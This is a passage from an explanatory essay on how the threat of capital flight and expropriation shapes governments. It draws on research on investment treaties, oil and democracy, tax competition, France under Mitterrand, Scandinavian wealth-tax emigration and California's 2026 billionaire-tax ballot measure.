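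ConocoPhillips then tried arbitration. Under an investment treaty, a government promises to compensate foreign investors if it expropriates them, and the promise often covers new taxes or rules that have the same effect as seizure. The investor can take the dispute to an international tribunal instead of the government's own courts. If the government in the plant example expected to pay 40 in compensation, that would cost it 4 a year at 10 per cent interest. Breaking its promise would then gain it 6 a year instead of 10. A treaty can therefore be enough to deter a government that expects some further investment, but it won't stop one that expects none.

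Investors have brought hundreds of these cases and have won or settled many of them. Collecting the money is harder when a government refuses to pay. A World Bank tribunal awarded ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion in 2019, and five years later Venezuela still hadn't paid most of it. Along with many other creditors, the company had to pursue Venezuelan property abroad, including the parent of Citgo, an American oil refiner. Arbitration therefore works best against governments that own valuable property abroad or want to keep borrowing there. Governments can also withdraw from the system. Between 2007 and 2012, Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela left the convention that set up the World Bank's tribunals, although treaties often go on protecting existing investments for years.

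A local partner also offers protection, because a government may hesitate to take property from its own supporters. This worked well for foreign power companies in Indonesia while President Suharto was in office. One of them, Paiton Energy, had a shareholder with ties to Suharto's family and a contract to sell electricity at about 8.5 cents a kilowatt-hour. After Suharto fell in 1998, the state electricity company went to court to cancel the contract, and Paiton eventually accepted a little under 5 cents. The next government could call the original terms corrupt because the family connection had helped Paiton get them.

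Partners with a broader base of support may last longer, but local businesses don't always want a foreign owner to stay. A manufacturer that hopes to buy a seized factory cheaply, for example, will side with the government. Decker and Bucheli link expropriations to political alliances within a country, which depend partly on how strong organized labour and domestic business are.

The last substitute, and the one that hurt Iran most, is to keep something the plant needs outside the country. Suppose the plant earns 15 a year with parts and designs from its parent company but only 4 without them. The government can collect 5 a year in tax or seize the plant and get 4, so it chooses the tax. It could still demand a higher tax, but the company can respond by withholding the parts.

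Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, argues that the obsolescing bargain describes mines better than factories, because where technology keeps changing and a company's plants in different countries depend on one another, bargaining power shifts to the government very slowly and may shift towards the company. A copper mine can run for years on familiar methods, while a car plant that uses imported engines, or a data centre that needs new chips every few years, soon loses value without its supplier. This dependence protects the company less as the technology matures and other suppliers appear. It also gives the company a reason to limit what it teaches local engineers, although that training is one of the benefits the government hoped to get from the investment.

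### Oil and dictatorship

All of these arrangements protect a foreign owner from a government. Nationalization makes the government the owner, and whoever controls the government then controls the wealth. By 2012, national oil companies held at least 73 per cent of the world's oil reserves.

Boix expects countries that depend on oil to remain dictatorships, because a small ruling group that lives on oil income could lose almost all of it to a democratic government and can use it to pay for repression. He found that fuel exporters were less often democratic, but this doesn't establish that his explanation is right. Geddes points out in *What Causes Democratization?* that scholars usually attribute this pattern to rulers' ability to buy support without collecting taxes.

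*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and concludes that robust evidence shows petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. It singles out petroleum among minerals, which immobility does not easily explain. A copper deposit is just as hard to move as an oilfield, but it usually brings a government much less money.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. Most earlier studies compared oil states with other countries over a few decades. Such comparisons can mislead, because a country may depend on oil because bad government has kept other industries from growing, or something in its history may explain both the dictatorship and the lack of other industry. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general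 tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Geddes describes an earlier study in which Michael Herb used a measure of development that left out oil income and also found that dependence on resource income had no effect on democracy.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find that from about 1980 oil clearly made transitions to democracy less likely. They attribute the change to the nationalizations and higher taxes of the 1970s, which gave governments much of the profit that foreign companies had kept.

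Andersen and Ross better explain why a study covering two centuries would miss the effect. Their result also counts against Boix's reading, because oil was as immovable in 1950 as in 1980, but different people received the money. Still, many countries without oil also became democratic after 1980, and the oil states may have been left out of that wave for other reasons, such as Western support for the Gulf monarchies.

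Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can promote either authoritarianism or democracy. It makes control of the government more valuable, which encourages coups and repression. But it also pays for public spending that voters would otherwise finance by taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from elections. Dunning expects the second effect to be stronger where private wealth is very unequal and oil doesn't dominate the economy.

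The earlier example of rich and poor can illustrate this if voters want a fixed amount of public spending, equal to what they would have raised in taxes without oil. Suppose oil brings in a fifth as much as all other income. Under repression, the richest tenth keep the oil money, which is worth 2 to each of them. In a democracy, it pays for public spending and lets voters cut taxes. In the very unequal country, where each rich person owns 8.2, the tax falls from 80 to about 34 per cent and each rich person gains 3.8, so oil makes democracy relatively more attractive to them. In the fairly equal country, where each owns 2.8, the tax was only 20 per cent without oil. Each gains about 0.6 from oil in a democracy, less than the 2 they would gain under repression, so oil makes repression relatively more attractive.

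Venezuela is Dunning's main example. It was a democracy from 1958, while most of its neighbours had military governments at some point. Oil revenue let its elected governments spend heavily without taxing the rich much. This arrangement came under strain when oil revenue fell in the 1980s and 1990s and conflict over redistribution grew.

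## Whom does the threat of exit serve, and whom does it weaken?

Most governments lack Venezuela's oil income and need owners to invest, so an elected parliament has as much reason as a king to fear that wealth will leave. Some economists welcome this threat because they think elected governments also take too much. Others think it lets a rich minority overrule the voters.

### Governments as competitors

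In *The Power to Tax* (1980), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan assumed that a government collects as much revenue as it can, whoever elected it. They called this government Leviathan. Elections restrain it only loosely, because voters choose every few years and know little about most public spending. Brennan and Buchanan wanted constitutions to limit taxation, but they thought competition between governments could also help limit it. If people and capital can move between many jurisdictions, one that wastes money will lose some of its tax base. On this view, governments that agree on a common minimum tax act like companies that fix prices.

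Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) described a gentler kind of competition, in which households move to the town whose taxes and services suit them best. A family might choose good schools and high taxes, while a retired couple chooses neither. In the modern version that Wilson describes in *Theories of Tax Competition*, landowners run each town and try to raise the value of their land by attracting residents. Each resident pays a tax equal to the cost of serving him, and no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The model requires many towns and free movement between them. It also rules out taxing the rich to help the poor, because the rich would move to a town that didn't charge them for it.

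The political scientist Barry Weingast applied the idea to economic growth in 1995. He argued that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. His solution was a federation in which regional governments regulate their own economies, can't block trade with one another and can't count on the central government to pay their debts. A region that mistreats its businesses then loses them to its neighbours. Weingast thought this helped to explain growth in eighteenth-century England, the nineteenth-century United States and China after 1979. The arrangement needs a central government that can keep the regions' borders open but won't seize the wealth itself, and competition among the regions doesn't produce one.

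### Why public services may suffer

Competition can do harm even if every government wants only what its residents want. George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski showed this in a 1986 model that Wilson uses as the starting point for later work.

Suppose a town contains 1,000 of capital, whose owners can earn 5 per cent after tax anywhere. The town taxes capital at 2.5 per cent to pay for public services, so an investment there has to earn 7.5 per cent before tax. If the town raises the tax to 2.6 per cent, some investments no longer earn enough, and 8 of capital leaves. The owners still earn 5 per cent, so they lose nothing. The town's workers have less capital to work with, and their wages fall by about 1. But the town collects only about 0.8 more, because it has less capital to tax. Its residents give up 1 in wages for 0.8 of services, so the town should raise the tax only for services worth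 at least 1.25 times what they cost.

The general rule is that a government expands services until

MB = MC / (1 − τε),

where MB is the benefit of a little more spending and MC is its cost. The tax as a share of the return before tax is τ, which is a third in the example. The response of capital, ε, is the percentage that leaves when the cost of using capital rises by 1 per cent, here 0.6.

The departing capital goes to other towns, which tax it at 2.5 per cent and collect the missing 0.2. If all the towns raised their taxes together, the capital would have nowhere to go and each town would collect the full 1. Acting alone, each town turns down a service worth 1.1 times its cost, although they would all be better off if they all provided it. Wilson quotes the economist Wallace Oates, who predicted in 1972 that competition would most hurt programmes "that do not offer direct benefits to local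 business".

A town loses nothing when capital leaves if its tax on that capital only covers the cost of the roads and other services the capital uses. So Tiebout doesn't really contradict Zodrow and Mieszkowski. Competing governments can charge mobile owners for the services they use, but have trouble charging them for anything else.

### Lindblom's prison

Owners can punish a government without moving their money abroad, by declining to invest. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that many reforms are automatically punished by unemployment or a sluggish economy. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that a government in a market economy can't compel anyone to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. A company that shelves a new plant because of a higher minimum wage may have no interest in politics and need not have consulted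 any other company. But politicians know that voters blame them for unemployment, so they drop the reform or never propose it.

Lindblom therefore rejected the view of business as one pressure group among many, competing with unions and churches for politicians' attention. He saw no easy way out, because democracies had arisen only alongside markets. Farrelly adds that the problem is worse in an open economy, where a government has to offer businesses enough to keep them from leaving.

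Some of the punishment Lindblom describes would occur whoever owned the companies. If a country doubled its minimum wage overnight, a bakery owned by its workers might have to close too. Owners have a veto only over policies that the economy could afford but that they would rather not pay for. Lindblom doesn't separate these policies from those that would cause damage under any form of ownership.

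Jeffrey Winters studied the same pressure under a dictatorship in *Power in Motion* (1996), his book on Indonesia. General Suharto took power in the 1960s with an empty treasury, and in 1967 his ministers met Western executives in Geneva to discuss what would persuade them to invest. High oil prices in the 1970s gave the government money of its own, so it put more restrictions on foreign investors and steered business to local allies. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, it loosened many of its rules. Suharto ruled throughout, so a change of leader can't explain these shifts. Mobile capital restrained him when he needed it, but investors used their influence to get better terms for themselves. Indonesians did not get a free election until after he fell in 1998.

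### Theft and taxes

An owner deciding whether to leave compares the cost of moving with what he pays and what he gets back if he stays. He may put up with a higher tax if a new port raises his profits, but a hospital that a parliament funds and he never uses is worth no more to him than a dictator's palace. The threat of exit therefore pushes every kind of government towards spending that benefits mobile owners.

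A vote doesn't settle whether a tax is theft. A majority can vote to strip an unpopular minority of its property, and a dictator can levy a modest tax that most people think fair. Someone has to judge the purpose of a tax and how the government decided on it, which courts and elections at least attempt to do. The threat of exit also gives people influence in proportion to the money they can move, so one owner with 1,000 has as much influence as a thousand people with 1 each.

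In *Dictators don't compete*, Genschel and colleagues (2016) argue that the threat of exit restrains democracies more than dictators. One plausible reason is that a low tax rate attracts few investors to a country whose ruler can raise it at any time, so he gains little by offering one. If they are right, the threat can't be defended on the ground that it restrains dictators more.

The threat of exit can hurt the people who are able to leave, because a ruler who can tax them only lightly has less reason to invest in their productivity. In *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (2005), Acemoglu models a self-interested ruler who taxes his subjects and can also invest in things that make them more productive. Suppose a road would cost him 5 and add 30 to the merchants' income. He builds it if he can tax that income at 20 per cent, which brings him 6, but not if the threat of exit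 limits him to 10 per cent, which would bring him only 3. Without the road, the merchants lose the 24 they would have kept at the higher rate.

### Do governments depend on investors?

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the logic of Lindblom's claim with a formal model. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), they concluded that almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment, if the government uses the right taxes.

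A government can tax profits without giving owners a reason to invest less if it taxes only the profits they don't reinvest. Suppose an owner has made a profit of 100, can invest it at 10 per cent, and faces a 50 per cent tax on whatever he takes out of the business. If he takes out the 100 now, he keeps 50. If he reinvests it and takes out 110 next year, he keeps 55. Waiting turns 50 into 55, so he earns the same 10 per cent he would with no tax. The government gets half of what owners would otherwise have consumed.

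Suppose there is no tax this year and owners expect a 50 per cent tax next year. An owner can take out 100 now and keep all of it, or reinvest it and keep 55 after the tax, so he takes the money out. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore found that governments can depend on investors after all, because redistribution that would do no harm once in place reduces investment while owners are expecting it.

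In a later article, *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995), Wallerstein and Przeworski argued that open borders change this less than most people assume. If taking money abroad counts as taking it out of the business, the owner has only 50 left to invest abroad, and at a 10 per cent return he again ends up with 55. Mobility tightens the limit on taxation only when investors expect taxes to rise. They concluded that mobility was not a compelling explanation for the fall in tax rates over the previous 15 years.

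Their argument assumes that the tax office can see the profit. A multinational company can often avoid the tax by reporting its profit in a low-tax country, without moving a machine. The argument also requires stability, which is hard for a democracy to provide. A party that wants to tax the rich usually has to tell the voters, which also warns the rich, so any election it might win can set off the harmful waiting period.

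There is some evidence that governments respond to weak investment. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, followed 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment was associated with lower tax burdens on companies later, especially during economic crises. But the response was fairly small and varied with the politics of the government in power, so the market constraint that Lindblom called a prison seems to have left governments a good deal of discretion.

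### France, 1981–83

François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981 on a promise to nationalize the banks and several of the largest industrial companies. Share prices fell sharply, and investors sold francs so quickly that the central bank had to spend heavily from its reserves to support the currency. The new government tightened France's exchange controls. Residents who wanted foreign shares had to buy them from other residents, so their purchases did not drain the country's foreign currency.

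Some owners kept assets out of the state's hands before France's nationalization law took effect. The bank Paribas was on the government's list, but friendly investors took control of its Swiss subsidiary in the autumn of 1981, so the state never got the subsidiary. Shareholders who stayed received more than the government had first planned to pay, because the Constitutional Council ruled in January 1982 that it had to raise their compensation.

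Meanwhile the government raised the minimum wage, pensions and family benefits, hoping that consumer spending would revive the economy. Most of France's trading partners were in recession and cutting back, so the trade deficit grew as French consumers bought more imports while foreigners bought few extra French goods. French prices were also rising about twice as fast as German ones. The franc was tied to the German mark through the European Monetary System, and the exchange rate would clearly have to change. The government devalued the franc in October 1981, June 1982 and March 1983.

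The controls did hold back some money. Interest rates on francs outside France, where the controls didn't apply, rose far above those in Paris before each devaluation, and that gap could not have lasted if people had been free to lend across the border. But an importer who expected a devaluation could pay his foreign suppliers early, and an exporter could delay bringing his earnings home. These bets against the franc were hard to forbid because they were part of ordinary trade.

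In March 1983, Mitterrand had to choose between leaving the European Monetary System and cutting spending. He stayed in, and his government cut spending, raised taxes and limited French tourists to 2,000 francs a year for holidays abroad. Over the following years France gave up most of its capital controls, as did Japan, Italy, Sweden and several other countries that Wallerstein and Przeworski list.

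Capital flight made Mitterrand's programme more expensive, but the episode is weaker proof that investors can defeat an elected government than writers often suggest. France would have had to pay for its extra imports even if no rich person had moved a franc, and Mitterrand could have let the currency float, as some of his advisers urged. He gave up much less on redistribution than on growing faster than France's neighbours at a fixed exchange rate. The fifth week of paid holiday and retirement at 60 survived, and the nationalized companies stayed in public hands until voters elected a right-wing parliament in 1986. France still taxes heavily. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) puts its taxes at 43.9 per cent of national income in 2023, the second-highest share among the organization's mostly rich members.

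### The race to the bottom

Taxes on mobile capital have not fallen towards zero, although the simplest models of tax competition predict that they would. Gordon (1990), in *Can Capital Income Taxes Survive in Open Economies?*, set out the reasoning for a small open economy. Such a country shouldn't tax capital invested within its borders, because the capital would leave and the country's workers would bear the cost. It should instead tax its residents on what they earn anywhere in the world. But residents can easily hide foreign earnings, which may leave no tax on capital income.

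Freeman and Quinn reported in a draft of their article that corporate tax revenue in OECD countries rose on average from 2.5 per cent of national income in 1970 to 3.6 per cent in 2005, even as tax rates fell. The OECD's later figures, also as percentages of national income, show a sharp drop in the financial crisis and then a further rise.

| | 1965 | 1990 | 2007 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
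| Corporate income tax | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Personal income tax | 6.8 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Social security contributions | 4.5 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Value added tax | 0.7 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| All taxes | 24.9 | 30.8 | 32.9 | 31.5 | 33.7 |

Poorer countries have seen the same thing. Across the 135 countries and territories in the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues*, average corporate tax revenue rose from 2.5 per cent of national income in 2000 to 3.5 per cent in 2023. Meanwhile, the average official rate fell from 28.0 per cent in 2000 to 21.5 per cent in 2019, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026). It then stopped falling and was 21.2 per cent in both 2020 and 2026. Many governments adopted a global minimum tax between those years.

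Revenue can rise while rates fall only if governments are taxing more profit. The two averages cover slightly different countries, but together they imply that taxed profits grew by roughly 85 per cent relative to national income between 2000 and 2023. Some of this growth came from closing loopholes, since governments that cut their rates after the mid-1980s often removed tax reliefs at the same time. Companies also became more profitable in many countries.

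Another part of the growth may be a side effect of the low rates. Ganghof and Genschel (2008), in *Taxation and democracy in the EU*, argue that competition over company taxes puts pressure on personal income taxes. If the top personal rate is 50 per cent and companies pay 20 per cent, a well-paid consultant can set up a company and leave her earnings in it. Corporate tax revenue rises, but the government collects less from her than before. Rising corporate tax revenue is therefore weak evidence that competition has done no harm. If companies had reported the same profits in 2023 at the old average rate of 28 per cent, the tax would have raised about 4.6 per cent of national income instead of 3.5.

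Capital tax rates have stayed well above zero, which the simplest models of tax competition can't explain. Plümper, Troeger and Winner (2009), in *Why is There No Race to the Bottom in Capital Taxation?*, add budget limits and voters' sense of fairness to those models. A government that cuts taxes on capital has to borrow, spend less or tax something else. Voters resist spending cuts, and lenders or budget rules limit borrowing, so the burden usually falls on wages and consumption. Many voters will punish a government that taxes a nurse at 35 per cent and a shareholder at 5. Governments therefore cut capital taxes less when budgets are tighter and voters care more about fairness.

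Small countries also have more reason to undercut large ones than the reverse. Suppose a small country has 100 of capital, its neighbour has 1,000, and both tax it at 30 per cent. If the small country cuts its rate to 20 per cent, it needs to attract another 50 to break even, which is only 5 per cent of its neighbour's capital. The large country would need another 500 to break even on the same cut, but its small neighbour has only 100. Large countries therefore often do better by accepting some losses. They can do this because, as Troeger (2013) points out, capital is still only partly mobile.

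Wage earners probably bore much of the cost of tax competition. In *Tax Competition and Income Inequality*, Plümper and Troeger (2012) conclude that competition neither ended the taxation of capital nor destroyed the welfare state, but shifted the tax burden from capital to labour. The rise in social security contributions and value added tax in the table is consistent with this, although ageing populations and new OECD members also changed the averages. Governments mostly kept their services, although Zodrow and Mieszkowski had predicted they would provide too few, and made less mobile people pay for them. Steuart had similarly expected landowners to pay when money escaped.

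### Swiss towns

None of this shows whether lower taxes on mobile wealth are good or bad for citizens. Competition pushes down taxes under governments that serve their residents well as well as under self-serving "Leviathan" governments, so researchers can't detect Leviathan by checking, as they used to, whether taxes are lower where people have many small jurisdictions to choose from. Brülhart and Jametti (2019), in *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, found a way to distinguish the two kinds of government in Switzerland, where municipalities set their own tax rates.

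In some municipalities, citizens decide on taxes directly. In others, elected officials have more say, and so more scope to raise money for their own purposes. Brülhart and Jametti compared large and small municipalities of each kind between 1990 and 2009, because small ones face more competition for their tax base.

Small municipalities might set taxes too low because they fear losing people to the next town, but they might also set them too high. A town and its canton (the Swiss equivalent of a state) tax the same people and businesses, so when a town's high taxes drive one of them out of the canton, the canton loses revenue as well. A small town's residents bear very little of that loss, so the town has less reason to consider it when setting taxes.

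Where citizens had direct control, smaller municipalities set higher taxes, which suggests that the second effect was stronger. Where officials had more control, this pattern disappeared. Brülhart and Jametti infer that competition kept these officials from raising taxes and that residents benefited.

This is the best evidence that exit can protect people from their own elected government. It comes from a country where even the officials in the study face referendums, and the authors expect the benefit to be larger where voters have weaker control. However, their model gives all citizens the same preferences and does not distinguish rich from poor, so it can't be used to test for the harm that worried Lindblom, where competition benefits mobile taxpayers at everyone else's expense. A tax cut that pleases the average resident in the model could still leave most real residents worse off.

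### Money in London, courts in Moscow

Mobile wealth could also do harm by removing the people most likely to demand better government. Hirschman noticed a similar effect on Nigeria's railways in the 1960s. Lorries competed with the trains for freight, but rail service stayed bad because the customers who cared most about it had switched to lorries and stopped complaining, and the railway could cover its losses with public money.

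Sharafutdinova and Dawisha (2017), in *The Escape from Institution-Building in a Globalized World*, argue that Russian owners treated their country's courts in the same way. Owners could register a company in Cyprus, keep its profits in Switzerland and settle disputes in England, which made them less inclined to press for the rule of law at home. Boris Berezovsky and Roman Abramovich were two of the richest men Russia had produced. When Berezovsky sued Abramovich over shares in a Russian oil company, he did so in the High Court in London, which ruled for Abramovich in 2012. Small shopkeepers still needed Russian courts, but they had much less influence. The Russian state, like the railway, also had another source of money, which was oil and gas.

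Owners as a group might have gained a great deal from reform. Guriev (2017), in *How Transitional Institutions Could Transform Russia's Economy*, writes that democracies protect investors from expropriation better than dictatorships do, and that their economies grow faster as a result. But an owner who moves his money abroad is safer immediately, whatever other owners do. Getting honest courts would require many owners to campaign together, and the courts would also help those who hadn't campaigned, so each owner has good reason to leave the campaigning to others.

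The best reply is that Russian owners would probably have achieved no more if they had been unable to leave. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, stayed in Russia and paid for opposition parties and civic groups. The authorities arrested him in 2003, he spent ten years in prison, and the state took most of his company. His case suggests that owners kept quiet because speaking up was dangerous. An exile with a house in London can at least criticize the government from safety. Owners who cannot leave may also seek the ruler's favour, which is quicker to get than an independent court and can be used against competitors.

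Western sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provided a rough test. They closed London and much of Europe to many Russian owners, while the Russian government restricted the movement of money out of the country. If exit had been the main obstacle to reform, owners should have begun to demand better courts. Instead, prosecutors used the existing courts to seize many private companies. In 2025 they won control of Domodedovo airport, near Moscow, partly on the ground that its owners were residents of foreign countries. The test is unfair because the war made every kind of dissent more dangerous, but it suggests that closing the exit helps reform only where owners can complain without losing their remaining property.

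## How much wealth really leaves, and can governments stop it?

War and sanctions left many Russian owners cut off from their wealth in at least one country. Most rich countries let residents leave and take their money with them, so researchers can measure how many do. Some of the best records are in Scandinavia, where governments have taxed wealth directly and can match taxpayers to the companies they own.

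### Rich people who move

In 2006 Sweden unexpectedly moved to abolish its wealth tax, which took 1.5 per cent of a household's wealth above a threshold each year. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025), in *Taxing Top Wealth*, compared households rich enough to owe the tax with households just below them. After the repeal, the richer group became 30 per cent less likely to leave Sweden. Two earlier reforms in Denmark produced similar responses.

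The effect on the number of rich people was much smaller, because few of them left in any year. By these estimates, one percentage point of wealth tax causes about 1.7 more wealthy people per thousand to leave each year and 0.5 fewer to arrive. In the long run, this reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. For each extra dollar the tax raises, the government loses 22 cents because people move and 54 cents because those who stay save less, avoid the tax or hide what they have.

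Sweden's wealth tax exempted stakes of more than a quarter of a private company, so many entrepreneurs had little to escape. Norway taxes such stakes, and its rich responded more strongly. In 2022 a new government raised the top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 per cent and also increased the tax on dividends. In *Curbing Tax Flight?*, Blandhol (2025) compared households worth more than 100 million kroner (about $10 million) with those worth 15 to 25 million. The share of the richer group leaving each year rose from 0.2 per cent to more than 2 per cent, while the share of the other group hardly changed. Those who left were about twice as rich as those who stayed.

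Norway's jump covers only one year, and some people may have brought forward a move they were already planning, so it may overstate the long-run effect. Blandhol's economic model, fitted to the jump, predicts that wealth tax revenue will eventually fall by more than 80 per cent. By contrast, the Swedish estimate implies that a country would lose about half a per cent of its wealthy taxpayers if it raised its wealth tax rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

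People move more readily within a country than between countries. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) reviews studies of Spain and Switzerland, where regions set their own wealth taxes. In those studies, one percentage point of tax leads a region to lose roughly 10 per cent of its taxable wealth through moves. In Switzerland, reported wealth falls by 43 per cent in total, so moving accounts for only about a quarter of the drop.

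Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson studied the 400 richest Americans in *Taxing Billionaires* (2023). Until 2001 the federal government gave a credit for state estate taxes, so a billionaire's heirs owed the same total wherever he died. After Congress phased out the credit, the number of billionaires in states with an estate tax fell by 35 per cent relative to other states, and older billionaires were the most likely to move. Most states still gained by keeping the tax, because a billionaire's death brought in about $165 million on average, usually more than the income tax the state lost from those who had moved away.

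### Companies that stay

A rich person who moves abroad usually can't take his company with him. When owners left Sweden, employment at their companies fell by 33 per cent, mostly because some of the companies closed. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45 per cent of the closed companies, and the workers lost little pay in the long run. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that the departures caused by one percentage point of wealth tax lower national employment by 0.02 per cent and output by 0.10 per cent.

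In Norway, companies whose owners left lost 12.6 per cent of their revenue relative to companies whose owners stayed. This may be partly because owners must spend fewer than 61 days a year in Norway to stop being taxpayers there, which makes a business harder to run. Adam Smith warned that wages would fall when owners of capital left. The Scandinavian evidence supports the direction of his prediction, but the losses are small because most productive assets stay where they are.

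### Money in tax havens

Money can go abroad while its owner stays at home. Suppose a Frenchman buys American shares through a Swiss bank and tells nobody. The United States records that a foreigner owns the shares, but France has no record of them, and Switzerland doesn't count them as Swiss-owned. Worldwide, countries therefore report more securities owned by foreigners than securities owned abroad. Economists use the gap to estimate how much wealth people hold in tax havens.

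In *Who Owns the Wealth in Tax Havens?* (2018), Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman combined this gap with figures on foreigners' bank deposits in each haven to estimate that households held the equivalent of 10 per cent of the world's annual output offshore. The figure was a few per cent of national output in Scandinavia, about 15 per cent in continental Europe, and around 60 per cent in the Gulf states and some Latin American countries.

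High taxes don't explain this pattern, since Scandinavia has some of the highest in the world. The three economists found that oil, political or economic instability and closeness to Switzerland were better predictors. This fits the idea that people move money to escape bad government. But much of the money from oil states may belong to rulers and their friends, who have no reason to fear the government while they run it.

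The EU Tax Observatory, a research group that Zucman directs, updated the figures in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*. Offshore wealth was still about a tenth of world output in 2022, but owners were evading tax on only about a quarter of it, down from nearly all a decade earlier.

### Proposition 40

California recently came close to taxing the wealth of its billionaires. By July 2026 the state had about 250 known billionaires with $2.3 trillion between them, according to Boll and colleagues. They paid only around $3 billion a year in state income tax, because most of their wealth was in shares they hadn't sold. A health workers' union proposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, excluding real estate and most pensions. Most of the money would have replaced federal health funding that Congress had cut. The proposal went to voters in November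 2026 as Proposition 40.

The measure's drafters tried to keep people from avoiding the tax by leaving. They applied it to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. Only 77 days separated that date from the measure's first filing, according to the Hoover Institution's *Prop 40*. California also makes it hard to stop being a resident. Someone who buys a house in Miami but still goes to work in Silicon Valley will probably remain a California resident.

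The two sides disagreed about who had left before the deadline. Hoover, a right-leaning research institution at Stanford, counted at least six billionaires who had publicly left. This group, which included Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, owned about $536 billion, or nearly 30 per cent of the wealth the measure would have taxed. Boll and colleagues think Page may have left in time, along with three less wealthy men, including the investor Peter Thiel. They doubt that Brin did, because he still worked at Google's parent company and reportedly spent half his time in California.

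Other billionaires stayed. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he intended to remain even if the tax passed. Mark Zuckerberg bought property in Florida but promised to stay in California for eight years. He also arranged for his company, Meta, to help him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

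Estimates of what the tax would raise differed even more widely.

| Estimate | Raised by the wealth tax | Income tax lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Boll and colleagues, main estimate | $104 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Boll and colleagues, if four leavers escaped | $89 billion | $0.51 billion |
| State's Legislative Analyst | Tens of billions | Less than $1 billion |
| Hoover Institution | $40 billion | About $1 billion (implied) |

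Hoover concluded that California would end up $25 billion worse off, mainly because its economists assumed that billionaires who left would never return. A later revision made the loss larger. At the economists' discount rate of 1.5 per cent, losing $1 billion a year for ever is equivalent to losing $67 billion today, but if the loss ended after five years, it would be equivalent to less than $5 billion. A permanent loss of $0.6 billion a year would offset Hoover's $40 billion, and about $1.6 billion a year would offset the $104 billion. The Legislative Analyst's figures, in the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, are too broad to show which side was right.

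Boll and colleagues argue that a one-time tax gives nobody a reason to stay away permanently. Anyone who left after 1 January would still have owed it, so the only reason to leave would be fear of another tax, which would fade if none came. Hoover replies that the measure let the legislature amend the tax by a two-thirds vote, and that a "temporary" income tax increase from 2012 was still in force. Like the ruler with merchants' goods in his port, the state would have struggled to convince owners that it wouldn't surprise them again.

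Neither estimate came from a neutral party. Emmanuel Saez advised the measure's designers without pay, and one of its drafters, David Gamage, called the Hoover study a "bad faith analysis", as CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California’s Billionaire Tax Pay Off?* reports. The Hoover study counts Brin's fortune as gone, although he would have had trouble proving that he had left. The main estimate on the other side assumes that billionaires would avoid only a tenth of the tax and makes no allowance for courts striking part of it down.

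The opponents' main committee raised more than $333 million, some of it to promote two rival measures that could have cancelled the tax. Brin gave over $100 million and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave $45.6 million, according to *California voters defeat landmark billionaire tax in $333m ballot fight* (Randall, 2026). Opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. Supporters of the tax put Brin's wealth at nearly $300 billion, so he could have owed about $15 billion. Spending $100 million to avoid that bill made financial sense if it raised the chance of defeat by one percentage point.

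Backus (2026) reported in *California Prop 40 results* that early returns showed 55.6 per cent against the tax. The gap had narrowed to about 5.5 points, or roughly 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, when the Associated Press called the result on 9 November. California doesn't certify its final count until December.

The departures probably didn't decide the vote, since most of the billionaires were still in the state and the companies hadn't moved. One of the opponents' main arguments was that the tax would drive out companies and rich residents and cost the state $25 billion, and Governor Gavin Newsom gave similar warnings. The largest teachers' union and the state medical association also opposed the measure. Billionaires' money paid for much of the advertising that spread fear of further departures, and the race was close enough that this spending could easily have made the difference. We therefore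 can't tell from the result how much the fear or the money would have achieved alone.

Albert Hirschman expected owners with nowhere to go to rely on voice, and the residence date put many Californian billionaires in that position. Hoover itself points out that those who left would have had little reason to spend so much on defeating the tax if they had been sure of escaping it. The billionaires may also have won lasting protection, because one of the rival measures, Proposition 42, bans new taxes on financial and business assets. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reported that the measure led with 54 per cent in an early count, but its lead had narrowed by 9 November and nobody had yet called the result. The union says it may try again in 2028.

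### Stopping money at the border

National governments have tools that California lacks, and capital controls are the bluntest. French importers and exporters found ways around them in the 1980s. In *Capital Controls: Myth and Reality* (2011), Nicolas Magud, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reviewed the research and found little systematic evidence that limits on outflows had worked, except in Malaysia after the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

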